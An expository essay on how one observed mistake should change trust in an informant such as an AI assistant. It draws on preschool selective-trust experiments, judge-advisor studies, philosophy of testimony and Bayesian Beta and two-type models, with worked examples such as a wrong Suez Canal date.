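# How a single observed mistake should change trust in an AI informant

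## Learning from informants who sometimes err

People learn much of what they know from others, and increasingly from AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in ordinary language. Psychologists use the word "informant" for any source, human or machine, whose statements a person uses to learn something they have not checked. Learners sometimes notice an informant's mistake and must decide how much it should change what they believe next. This is an old question about testimony, and it has become a practical one for anyone who uses an AI assistant daily. Developmental psychologists have studied it in preschool children, and decision researchers have studied it in adults who take advice. Philosophers have asked when a hearer has the right to believe what someone says.

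Suppose a user asks an assistant when the Suez Canal opened, and the assistant answers 1859. The user knows it opened in 1869. (Digging began in 1859, so the mistake is understandable.) The user then asks about a treaty they know only by name. The assistant gives a date just as fluently, and the user has no way to check it.

There are three questions here. The first is how much trust should fall. If the user would have given the treaty date a nine in ten chance of being right before the mistake, should that chance now be eight in ten or five in ten? The second is how far the loss of trust should spread, whether to other dates, to history in general, or to the assistant's help with a tax form. The third is how long it should last, given that the assistant may get the next fifty questions right, or the company behind it may replace the underlying model next month. On each question, people may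 not do what a rational person would, and experiments on how people behave do not by themselves show how they should behave.

Trust here means the user's estimate of how likely the informant's next answer is to be right. It rests partly on the track record, which is the set of right and wrong answers the user has seen the informant give. The prior is what the user believed about the informant's accuracy just before the latest answer. Two priors can be at the same level but differ in firmness. For example, two users may both expect nine right answers in ten, one after checking several hundred answers and the other because the product looks professional. The Suez slip gives the first user little reason to change the estimate, but it gives the second user more, because that user has hardly any evidence for the estimate.

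### Trust and reliance

Reliance is acting on an informant's answer, whether or not one believes it. A person can reasonably rely on an informant they trust little, or decline to rely on one they trust a lot. A user who gives the assistant's treaty date a 60 percent chance of being right, and their own guess a 10 percent chance, is right to use the assistant's date in a pub quiz. The same user should look up a drug dose even if the assistant is right 95 times in 100. The right choice depends on the alternatives, the consequences of an error and the difficulty of checking, and seeing the assistant get the date of the Suez Canal wrong changes none of these. Calibrated reliance means relying on an informant when its answers are good enough for the purpose, and not otherwise.

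Researchers on automation usually treat trust as an attitude and measure it with a questionnaire. This rated trust is a poor guide to behaviour. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students who thought little of AI's accuracy but used it heavily, because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One complained that the AI was terrible at mathematics but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The students avoided asking their teaching assistants, even though they respected their knowledge. Interviews with eight volunteers cannot show how common this is, but they illustrate how availability and fear of judgment can lead people to use a source they consider inaccurate and avoid one they respect.

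Larger studies that measured behaviour had similar results. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that, among dermatologists who received AI advice, rated trust explained only 5.8% of the variance in how far they moved towards it. The link was stronger, at 21% to 24%, in the cases that matter most, where either the doctor or the AI was right but not both. Doctors who trusted the system more switched more often to good advice when they had been wrong, but also to bad advice when they had been right. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that harder and more uncertain tasks change people's reliance on AI systems without changing their trust.

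Trust and dependence can change separately, which affects how to interpret any experiment on mistakes. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, an automated aid grew more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. Rated trust did not change in either group, yet people's dependence on the aid's recommendations rose and fell with its reliability. A researcher who had only the trust ratings would have concluded that the errors had no effect. Measuring only behaviour can mislead too, because, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out, people may follow a machine whether or not they think it trustworthy.

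### The two-informant experiment

The standard experiment on this subject is structured like the Suez case. A child watches informants answer questions the child can already answer, then chooses between them on a question the child can't. Psychologists use it to study selective trust, the preference for learning from some informants over others, for instance because of their past accuracy. *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) describes the full procedure, with small changes from the original version.

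The child watches a film in which two women in differently coloured shirts sit at a table. A man puts a familiar object, such as a spoon, between them and asks each what it is called. One says "That's a spoon"; the other says "That's a duck." The experimenter stops the film and asks the child for the right name, to confirm that the child knows it. This happens with four objects, and in the simplest version one woman is always right and the other always wrong. The experimenter then asks which woman was not very good at answering.

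The child then sees an object they cannot name, such as a sprinkler head or a toilet's rubber flapper. Before either woman speaks, the experimenter asks which woman the child would like to ask. The film resumes, the women give different invented names ("a toma", "a danu"), and the experimenter asks what the child thinks the object is called. A child who ignored the earlier answers would pick each woman about half the time.

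Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, tested three- and four-year-olds. Children who could consistently say which informant had been reliable or unreliable later preferred new names from the reliable one, while the others accepted names from either. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, followed with three experiments on 119 children. Four-year-olds predicted which informant would be right in future, sought her out and accepted her names, but three-year-olds did none of this. When the poor informant admitted not knowing the names instead of giving false ones, however, both age groups preferred the knowledgeable speaker. The preference also extended to nonverbal information.

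Koenig and Harris suggested that three-year-olds do not yet understand false belief, the fact that someone can sincerely think a spoon is a duck, and so can make sense of ignorance but not of error. Pasquini and colleagues tried a duller explanation, that the younger children lose track of who said what. The coloured shirts, fixed seats and an extra familiar object were there to help them, and with that help three-year-olds did choose the accurate informant over one who was always wrong, although most of them failed a standard test of false belief. Memory, then, accounts for at least part of the age difference. (The same paper varied the rate of error and so reached the case of the single mistake, which an informant who is wrong every time cannot represent.)

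The basic effect has held up across studies. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2019), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, pooled 51 studies of children aged three to six and found a medium-to-large preference for the knowledgeable informant, which was stronger at four than at three. Three-year-olds showed no preference between a knowledgeable but unpleasant informant and a pleasant one who knew less, while older children preferred the knowledgeable one.

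Discovering that an informant is unreliable can also change how children judge what the informant said earlier. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested 42 five-year-olds by reversing the usual order. Two speakers first gave the same new word to different objects, and one of them later began misnaming familiar things, calling a baby a car and an apple a house. When asked again about the new word, 69% of the children chose the reliable speaker's object, and more than half of those gave her reliability as the reason. This is evidence against the theory that children merely pay more attention to accurate speakers while learning, because here they heard the word before either speaker had shown any sign of accuracy. The question of how far distrust should spread therefore also covers earlier answers, and the user who catches the Suez slip might reasonably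 recheck the dates that the assistant gave last week.

*(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* criticizes the method, reviewing work in which children as a group sided with the accurate informant while individual children's choices shifted with the order of presentation, their mood or a wish to be silly. The method also can't measure how far a child's trust in an informant has fallen, because a forced choice between two informants shows only which one the child trusts more.

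### The judge-advisor experiment

The adult counterpart gives a number. In a judge-advisor experiment, the participant (the judge) first makes an estimate, then sees someone else's, then may revise. One early version asked people in what year the Suez Canal opened, as Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, recount; later versions replaced the human adviser with a machine. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

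weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A judge who guesses 1840, sees an adviser's estimate of 1870 and settles on 1849 has moved 9 of a possible 30 years, which gives the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it. If the two estimates are independent and equally good, the halfway point has the smallest expected error, so 0.5 is a natural benchmark. A better adviser should get more weight.

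People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, meaning that they move about 30% of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found that the description of the adviser was the only characteristic that independently predicted this weight. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the adviser sounded expert. The gap between poor and neutral was only five percentage points. These are mostly reactions to a description, though, and people may react differently when they see an adviser make a mistake.

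A low weight on advice does not always indicate low trust. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants saw the right answer after every trial, and in one experiment the researchers also told them how they and the adviser compared. Participants adjusted to better and worse advisers, but still favoured their own judgement where nothing justified it. Because people give too little weight to advisers they have no reason to doubt, the effect of a mistake shows in the change in weight from before the mistake to after it.

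Average weights can also hide differences in how people use advice. Love and colleagues describe earlier work in which the weights clustered at 0, 0.5 and 1, meaning that people kept their own answer on some trials, split the difference on others, and fully adopted the advice on the rest. A fall of 0.1 in the average after a mistake could therefore mean that everyone moved slightly less toward the advice, or that one person in ten went from adopting it to ignoring it. In their own experiment, 89 people judged the proportions of blue and orange in a display with advice from a machine. Each person completed enough trials to be analyzed separately, and simple averaging was the most common strategy.

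### Trust by default

Both experiments measure how people treat informants who differ in quality, but neither establishes how much people should trust an informant before observing them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, called epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. People can be vigilant and still trust others; the opposite of vigilance is blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but keep a low-level watch on others' paths and become more alert when someone looks drunk or distracted. With informants, people monitor competence (whether the informant knows) and benevolence (whether the informant means to share what they know). Both vary with the topic, so trust ideally should too, but adjusting it for each topic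 takes effort, and people often rely on a general impression.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a hearer may trust by default. John Locke thought that other people's opinions, even true ones, leave us "not one jot the more knowing". Modern reductionists such as Elizabeth Fricker hold, less severely, that a belief from testimony counts as knowledge only if the hearer has independent grounds, from perception or inference, for accepting it. Thomas Reid argued instead that humans naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they are entitled to believe it by default. Later defenders of his view argue that words could hardly have acquired stable shared meanings unless most statements were true. In Tyler Burge's version, a hearer may accept any intelligible statement "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so".

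Sperber and colleagues object that a hearer who trusts by default cannot recognise when to doubt unless they are already vigilant. They also question the best-known psychological evidence for default belief. Daniel Gilbert's team gave participants made-up statements about Hopi words, distracted them while a signal marked some of the statements as false, and found that they later remembered false ones as true. But the participants had no use for knowing that a "Monishna" is not a star. When other researchers used statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically.

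The default matters because it sets the level from which a mistake lowers trust. On Burge's principle, the user could accept the assistant's dates without a track record, and the question after the Suez slip is whether one wrong date is a strong enough reason to stop. A reductionist would ask what grounds the user had for trusting the assistant before the slip. If the user had checked many answers, the slip has to be weighed against them. If the user had checked none, there was little justified trust to lose. Reid's case is also harder to make for a machine, since he rested it on a disposition that God gave to human beings.

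In practice, people start with high trust in AI. In a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat on elections, public services, climate change, legal matters and health, and regular users trusted them more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that reliance on an AI adviser also tended to be high in the earliest trials and fell only with evidence of inaccuracy. Those participants had not yet seen this adviser get anything right, so their initial trust must have come from somewhere else, perhaps experience with other chatbots or a general readiness to believe. We can't tell from the level of this trust how firm it is, and so how much of it a first mistake should remove.

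## The view that a mistake should be weighed against the track record

Bayesian statistics expresses how firmly a person trusts an informant as a number, which they update using Bayes' rule. They multiply the earlier probability of each hypothesis about the informant by the probability of the new evidence if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. On this view, a mistake is one more observation, which counts against the informant while its earlier right answers still count in its favour.

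The main argument for this view is that other policies waste evidence. Ronfard and Lane (2018), in *Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant's ongoing accuracy*, point out that an informant who has been right two times out of two deserves more trust than one who has been right once out of once, because there is more evidence. The order of the answers shouldn't matter. As Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) note in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, a Bayesian who takes independent pieces of evidence one at a time ends with the same belief as one who takes them all at once. Suppose a user has checked 100 of an assistant's answers and found 90 right. Their trust should now be the same whether a given mistake came in the twelfth answer or the hundredth.

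### The arithmetic of one mistake

The simplest model assumes that the informant has a fixed accuracy, θ, which is the chance of a right answer to any question, whatever happened on the others. The user does not know θ, so their belief is spread over every value from 0 to 1. A convenient way to describe that spread is the Beta distribution, a family of curves whose height at each θ is proportional to

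θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1)

The numbers a and b work like a tally of imagined successes and failures, though they need not be whole numbers. The user's trust in the next answer is the average of the distribution, a/(a + b).

An informant with accuracy θ makes a mistake with probability 1 − θ. Bayes's rule therefore multiplies the curve by 1 − θ, which gives another Beta distribution with b raised by one. A single mistake lowers trust from a/(a + b) to a/(a + b + 1). A right answer would have raised a by one instead.

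| Prior | Trust before | Trust after one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| a = 9, b = 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| a = 90, b = 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

How far trust falls after a mistake depends on how firm the user's prior is as well as on its level. Of two users who both began at 0.90, the one whose prior carries the weight of 10 answers loses eight percentage points, and the one whose prior carries the weight of 100 loses one. The user with a = 1 and b = 1, who considers every level of accuracy equally likely, loses 17 points.

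If S is the total tally, a + b, one mistake removes a fraction 1/(S + 1) of the existing trust. Before the Suez slip, the treaty date had a nine in ten chance of being right. That chance should fall to eight in ten if the prior was worth eight answers, and to five in ten only if the prior was worth little more than one. So a person who says that trust should halve after one mistake implies that the earlier trust had about one answer's worth of evidence behind it.

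By the same arithmetic, it takes a/b right answers in a row to restore trust to its level before the mistake, which is nine for both users who started at 0.90. A firmer prior doesn't change this number, because it slows the recovery as much as it limits the fall. At 0.90, a mistake also moves the estimate nine times as far as a right answer does, so someone who reacts more to an assistant's errors than to its successes isn't necessarily being unfair to it.

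However, trust can recover only if the user keeps checking the AI. *How trust networks shape students' opinions about the proficiency of artificially intelligent assistants* (2025) models students who apply Bayes's rule to their marks. When a student uses the AI tool, the mark depends on the tool's proficiency plus some random variation, and when a student works alone, it depends on their own proficiency. A student who gives up the tool after one bad mark therefore gets no more evidence about it from their own work and can keep an unconfirmed low opinion of it indefinitely. One bad mark is also weaker evidence about a tool whose marks vary a lot.

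Researchers can also try to measure firmness. Before each of three tasks, Biswas and colleagues asked 240 participants how accurate they would believe the AI to be after seeing it give a single right or wrong answer. If someone says that one mistake would take them from 90% to 60%, their prior carries as much weight as two observed answers (0.6 divided by the drop of 0.3). *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), the researchers' reanalysis, could use such estimates for 440 of the 720 combinations of participant and task, and assumed a value of 10 for most of the rest. Many people may have no definite firmness in mind until the AI makes a mistake.

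Once the tasks began, participants adjusted their reports on average by about half as much as the model prescribed, but 67% of their reports did not change after an answer. Some of those unchanged reports may be sensible. With a prior of 90 and 10, a mistake lowers the estimate by less than one point on a scale of 0 to 100 and a right answer raises it by a tenth of a point, so an honest person who rounds would report no change.

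The usefulness of a tally depends on what it counts. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for studying trust in AI systems, uses the same Beta distribution but counts how often the user accepts or rejects the AI's advice, starting from a prior worth two decisions. Its tally therefore measures reliance rather than accuracy. If a user accepted ten wrong answers without noticing, it would record ten successes, while a tally of accuracy would record none.

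### Four rounds with one informant

Ronfard and Lane tested whether children behave roughly as they should under the Beta model. They used one informant instead of two, which let them measure how far trust in her fell. They tested 120 children aged four to seven, most of them at a science museum in Boston. In a series of videos, a woman called Tracy looked into two cups and said which one held a sticker. The child chose a cup, and then the video showed what was in both.

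Tracy was right in three of the four rounds. Her one false report came in the first, second or third round, chosen at random. About half the children then heard her say "I'm really sorry. I made a mistake", and the others saw her look up in silence. A second woman in the video always followed Tracy's advice, so that Tracy had someone to apologise to even when the child had ignored her.

The table gives the share of children who chose Tracy's cup, grouped by her record at that point. The last column gives the Beta model's predictions from a prior of a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, which counts as much as one observed answer.

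| Tracy's record so far | Children who followed her | Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| No rounds yet | 81 of 120 (68%) | 67% |
| Wrong once | 10 of 39 (26%) | 33% |
| Right once | 64 of 81 (79%) | 83% |
| Right once, wrong once | 38 of 78 (49%) | 56% |
| Right twice | 38 of 42 (90%) | 89% |
| Right twice, wrong once | 89 of 120 (74%) | 67% |

A child choosing at random would pick the cup Tracy named half the time. The children began well above that level, but after a mistake in the first round, most of them chose the cup she had not named. A mistake had less effect when it followed a better record. In the round just after the false report, 26% of the children followed her if the mistake came in round one, 51% if it came in round two and 86% if it came in round three.

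These results rule out two simpler strategies. Children who only counted mistakes would have trusted Tracy equally whether she had been wrong once in one round or once in three. Children who only tracked the proportion of mistakes would have trusted her equally before she had answered, after one right answer and after two, since the proportion is zero each time. Ronfard and Lane think children most likely used a single strategy that takes account of both right and wrong answers. Pasquini and colleagues had similarly concluded that four-year-olds track how often an informant errs, though they thought three-year-olds mistrust anyone who errs once.

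By the last round, every child had seen Tracy give two right answers and one wrong one, but the timing of the mistake varied by group. Tracy was followed by 67% of the children who saw the mistake in round one, 69% of those who saw it in round two and 86% of those who saw it in round three. The difference between the round-two and round-three groups became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, the apology and the children's opinions of Tracy. The difference between the round-one and round-three groups was not significant even then. The researchers concluded that timing had no robust effect, but with about 40 children in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. If there is an effect, it runs against the idea that a recent mistake reduces trust most. Among the 42 children who saw two right answers first, the share who followed Tracy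 fell only from 90% to 86% after the mistake, while the Beta model predicts a drop to 67%.

The apology made children more likely to say that Tracy had named the wrong cup by accident, but it didn't make them more likely to follow her. Children, especially older ones, rated her as less nice and less smart after the mistake, but their ratings had recovered by the end.

To produce this pattern, a prior must have a greater than b, so that trust starts above one half, and a less than b + 1, so that trust falls below one half after one mistake. Given a starting level of 68%, the whole prior can be worth no more than about three answers. A prior that weak seems reasonable for a stranger on a screen, but it is no reason to think that the same children would distrust a parent after one mistake with a sticker.

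However, the percentages describe a group's choices and don't show what any one child believed. If every child had thought Tracy 68% likely to be right and had wanted the sticker, all 120 would have followed her. The 68% could come from children who choose an option about as often as they think it will get them the sticker. It could equally come from a mixture of trusting, suspicious and careless children, each of whom changes their mind abruptly. The Beta model fits the group to within eight points in every row, but each child met Tracy only four times, too few to show whether the model describes any individual child.

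### When the informant may not want to help

The Beta tally treats all wrong answers alike. But Tracy had just looked into both cups, so a false report from her could suggest a trick more than ignorance. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, built a Bayesian model that separates these possibilities. An informant who knows the answer believes the truth, and one who doesn't know picks a belief at random. A helpful informant tends to say whatever will lead the listener to share that belief, and an unhelpful one tends to say whatever will lead the listener away from it. The learner sees only the answer and has to infer from it whether the informant is knowledgeable and whether they are helpful.

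The researchers gave knowledge and helpfulness each a Beta prior with a level and a strength, where the strength is the S of the simple model. For four-year-olds they set the strength at 1, and a level of 0.6 for both fitted the children's choices best. For three-year-olds they raised the strength to 3, and the best-fitting level for helpfulness was then 0.9. For a child's own preschool teacher they used a level of 0.95 and a strength of 5.

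This example uses the game with two cups and assumes for simplicity that helpful informants always name the cup they believe is correct and unhelpful ones always name the other. The informant has looked, so the child thinks it 90% likely that she knows which cup is correct. With the four-year-old's prior, the probability that she knows and misleads is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the probability that she doesn't know and names the wrong cup is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. After a false report, she is about seven times as likely to have misled the child knowingly as to have guessed wrong, and the child's estimate of how often she is helpful falls from 0.60 to 0.34. With the three-year-old's prior, the same report lowers the estimate only from 0.90 to 0.76.

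This difference matches a change in children's behaviour. In a study by Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber, which Shafto and colleagues used as one of their tests, an experimenter told children that a puppet was "a big liar" before it pointed to a cup. Four-year-olds chose the other cup about 77% of the time, while three-year-olds still believed the puppet. *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants* (Ronfard and Lane, 2019) describes the same split in games where the informant keeps naming the wrong container. Three-year-olds usually keep following the informant, while four- and five-year-olds soon pick the opposite container.

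Across four sets of experiments, the model's predictions correlated at 0.82 with what four-year-olds did, and models with only knowledge or only intent could not account for the results. Shafto and colleagues are cautious about the results for younger children, who may not have understood the word "liar". In the sticker game, Tracy's record predicted whether children followed her next time, but their opinions on whether she had misled them on purpose did not, which gives the richer model less support than one might expect.

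### When the user cannot check

In the cases so far, the learner has always found out the right answer. Users of an AI assistant often can't, and can judge only whether an answer sounds plausible. Philosophers have worked out what a Bayesian should do in that situation. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002), the user does not know whether a source, such as an instrument, is fully reliable, and so always right, or a randomiser whose reports are unrelated to the facts.

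Let r be the user's probability that the source is reliable, h the probability that its claim is true before anyone makes it, and c the chance that a randomiser would make it. In the simplest case, in which the source reports directly on the claim, hearing the claim changes both beliefs:

new trust in the source = r × h / (r × h + (1 − r) × c)

new belief in the claim = h × (r + (1 − r) × c) / (r × h + (1 − r) × c)

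Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether Bolivia, which has no coast, has a navy. The user thinks there is a 10% chance that it does and an 80% chance that the assistant is reliable. An unreliable assistant would answer at random, saying yes half the time. If the assistant says yes, the user's belief in the navy should rise from 0.10 to 0.50, and the probability that the assistant is reliable should fall from 0.80 to 0.44. When a trusted source makes a surprising claim, the user should find the claim more credible and trust the source less.

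Bolivia does have a navy, so the assistant has lost almost half its credibility for a correct answer, even though the Bayesian user reasoned correctly. This seriously limits the value of judging informants by plausibility, because the most useful informant knows things the user doesn't expect. The same rule increases trust in an informant who repeats what the user already believes, whether or not the belief is true.

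Small surprises also add up. The philosopher Robert Fogelin uses the term "reverse method" for trusting a witness less because what they say is improbable. *Low prior probability and witness reliability* recounts his example of Henry, who tells one mildly surprising story after another about meeting celebrities. No single story discredits him, but they are very unlikely to all be true. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, three unrelated claims that the user thinks are each 30% likely are enough to lower the probability that an assistant is reliable from 0.80 to 0.46.

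People seem to judge sources this way, although the evidence is mixed. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate a source's reliability from 0 to 10, then told them something the source had said, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Unexpected claims lowered the rating by 1.12 points on average, and expected ones raised it by 0.45. In a repeat with 79 people, expected claims again raised the rating, but unexpected ones lowered it by only 0.2 points, a change too small and uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

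The same researchers found that people believed a claim less after hearing it from an unreliable source. A source that answers at random should have no such effect. The result fits a rival model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, in which a source can be anything from always right to always wrong. However, an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supported Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise a source's reliability. The choice of model affects how much a single mistake should lower trust. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source never errs, so if the user knows that a claim is false (h = 0), trust falls to zero, however long the earlier record. They call this all-or-nothing source an idealisation, and it poorly describes an assistant that is right nine times in ten.

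Judging a source by the plausibility of its reports may not make beliefs more accurate. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, simulated agents who received ten reports from a source of unknown quality. Some revised their trust in the source according to how well each report fitted their current beliefs, while others kept a fixed, moderate trust. Their final beliefs were about equally accurate. The agents who revised their trust failed to detect even a source that was consistently wrong. They trusted it a little at first, came to believe its first false reports, and then took the later ones as confirmation. Checking a report against a known right answer avoids this circularity, so one answer that the user has checked can be worth more than many that merely sounded right.

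### An informant that changes

The Beta model assumes that answers are independent and that accuracy is fixed. These assumptions suit Tracy better than they suit an AI assistant, whose answers are often not independent. If an assistant confuses the date digging began on the Suez Canal with the date the canal opened, it may repeat the mistake each time someone asks and make the same one about other canals. Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second matching report from the same instrument always strengthens the case for a hypothesis, but their proof treats an unreliable instrument's reports as separate coin tosses. An assistant that picked up a wrong date in training does not produce it by a new toss each time, so hearing it twice adds very little support.

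A track record also contains less information when its answers are correlated. According to a standard formula in survey statistics, n answers with a correlation of ρ between each pair carry as much information about average accuracy as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 answers carry as much information as about nine independent ones. A user who treated the 100 answers as independent would adopt the firm prior in the first table and lower their trust by one point after a mistake. They should instead adopt something close to the weaker prior and lower their trust by about eight points.

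The assumption of fixed accuracy is harder to defend. Companies replace the models behind their assistants every few months, often under the same product name, and a user's record with the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one. The Beta model can allow for this by keeping a fraction w of the old tally, so that a and b become wa and wb. This leaves the level of trust unchanged but makes it respond more to each new observation.

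For the user with 90 successes and 10 failures, a mistake on the new model's first question lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.89 if the whole record carries over, to 0.82 if a tenth of it does, and to 0.45 if only a hundredth does. In all three cases, the user has followed Bayes's rule and weighed the mistake against the record. The rule doesn't determine how much of the record still applies, which depends on how much successive models resemble each other. If new models are usually more accurate, the user should also raise the starting level of trust, but can't work out from the old record how much to raise it.

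The user often does not know that a replacement has happened. One remedy is to let old evidence fade, for instance by multiplying both tallies by 0.95 before adding each new answer. Together the tallies can then never be worth more than 20 answers, and a mistake always removes at least a twentieth of the user's trust. This gives up the principle that order doesn't matter, because a recent mistake counts for more than an old one. The children in the sticker game showed no sign of doing this, which is reasonable in a four-round game with one person. Fading also helps the assistant, because old mistakes fade along with old successes. At this rate, the Suez slip would count for half as much after about 14 more checked answers.

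## The view that one mistake should cost most of an informant's credit

The strict view holds that informants come in types, and that a mistake matters mainly as a clue to the type. A mistake is diagnostic if a poor informant would make it much more often than a good one, and a diagnostic mistake can outweigh a good first impression. For example, a buyer should return a new pocket calculator that gets its first sum wrong, because working calculators almost never make mistakes and broken ones often do. The view also fits people when some have looked the answer up and others are guessing, and AI products that send each question to a stronger or a weaker model without showing the user which one answered.

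### Two types of informant

Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that an assistant is right 99 times in 100, and a 20% chance that it is right only 60 times in 100. Before any mistake, the user's trust in the next answer is the weighted average:

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.91

The good type gets 1% of questions wrong and the poor type 40%, so the poor type is 40 times as likely to make a mistake on any one question. After seeing a mistake, the user should revise the probability that this assistant is the good type:

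0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 0.09

Trust in the next answer falls to 0.09 × 0.99 + 0.91 × 0.60, which is 0.64. Another user who also applied Bayes's rule correctly, with the same initial trust of 0.91 but a Beta prior worth ten answers, would lower their trust only to 0.83.

They part because the first user was much less sure how good the assistant was. For any prior about a fixed accuracy, the first mistake lowers trust by

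variance of the user's belief about the accuracy / expected error rate

where the variance measures how widely the belief is spread around its average. Both users expect an error rate of about 9%, but the first user's belief has more than three times the variance of the second's. A Beta prior worth only 2.3 answers would produce the same initial fall as the two types do. Strictness about a first mistake therefore doesn't depend on believing in types. It needs only real uncertainty about the informant, and types are one way of being uncertain.

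The two kinds of prior differ more when the mistake comes later. A right answer is 1.65 times as likely from the good type as from the poor one (0.99 divided by 0.60), so a run of right answers soon makes the user almost certain that the assistant is the good type. The table shows trust just before and just after a first mistake.

| Right answers before the mistake | Two types | Beta prior worth ten answers |
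|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 → 0.64 | 0.91 → 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.98 → 0.81 | 0.94 → 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.97 → 0.94 |

After ten right answers, a mistake lowers trust less for the user who believes in types than for the user with the Beta prior, because the first user has concluded that the assistant is good and even a good assistant gets one question in a hundred wrong. If the first answer was wrong, that user's trust returns to the original 0.91 after eight right answers in a row, compared with eleven for the user with the Beta prior.

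So the two-type argument supports a large loss of trust when the mistake comes early in someone's use of an assistant. It doesn't support halving that trust over the Suez slip after months of checking the assistant's answers. Every mistake, however late, would destroy most of the user's trust only if the user believed that good informants never err, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model.

### The same mistake for every user

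Another reason for strictness applies to machines in particular, because copies of one model can give many people the same wrong answer. Suppose a history teacher sends thirty pupils to find out when the Suez Canal opened. If each pupil asks a different adult, and each adult has a nine in ten chance of knowing, about three pupils will return with a wrong year, probably not the same one. The class can find these mistakes by comparing answers. If all thirty ask the same AI assistant, they are asking copies of one model. Its answers vary somewhat because it chooses words partly at random, but all the pupils may still return with 1859 instead of 1869. Comparing answers would then make the wrong date look well supported.

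Once one pupil has come back with 1859 for the canal, the teacher should expect the same from most of the others, and should trust the assistant very little on that question. The wrong date does more harm when more pupils receive it, but the number who receive it has no bearing on whether the assistant's date for a treaty is right.

A school or hospital choosing one assistant for everybody does have to consider the harm its mistakes could do. It can reasonably require higher accuracy before relying on an assistant, and may reject one that an individual user would be right to keep. A good reputation is also weaker evidence when many people have seen the same answers, much as correlated answers weaken one user's record. If thirty colleagues have each seen the assistant answer the same ten questions correctly, they have little more than ten successes between them, not 300.

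### When another source is just as good

A user loses very little by being strict when an equally good source is available. Suppose a user has checked 100 answers from each of two assistants and found 90 right for each. One of them then gets the Suez date wrong. Its estimated accuracy falls only to 0.89, but if the two are equally cheap and convenient, the user should take the treaty question to the other one. The user then stops relying on the first assistant, at least for now, even though they trust it almost as much as before.

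This argument justifies only a change of informant. A small difference in price or speed could outweigh one percentage point of accuracy. If the second assistant then gets the treaty wrong, the two are equally credible again. If the second assistant shut down, the user would have good reason to go back to the first.

### Preschoolers and the single error

Some young children appear to treat one mistake as decisive. Pasquini and colleagues showed preschoolers films in which two women named four familiar objects and then gave conflicting names to unfamiliar ones. In the first experiment, 41 children at a child-care centre in Buffalo, New York, each saw three films with different women. In one film, one woman named all four familiar objects correctly and the other named none correctly. In another, one woman was right about all four and the other about only one. In the third, one woman made one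 mistake and the other made four.

That last pair tests the strict view. If a single mistake is enough to discredit someone, both women are discredited, and a child should have no preference between them.

The four-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman in all three films, but they could have done so by trusting anyone who was always right and distrusting anyone who was always wrong. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 57 children in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts, adding a pair for which these crude rules don't work, because one woman was right three times in four and the other once in four. The table gives the share of choices in which children accepted the more accurate woman's name for an unfamiliar object, where guessing would give 50%.

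| Accuracy of the two women | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0%, first experiment | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 0%, second experiment | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% | 51% | 62% |

Three-year-olds reliably accepted the better woman's names only when she had made no mistakes. The researchers concluded that children of this age regard everyone as trustworthy at first, but regard an informant as untrustworthy after one error. When the experimenter asked which woman was not very good at answering, some of the children objected because they thought neither was very good.

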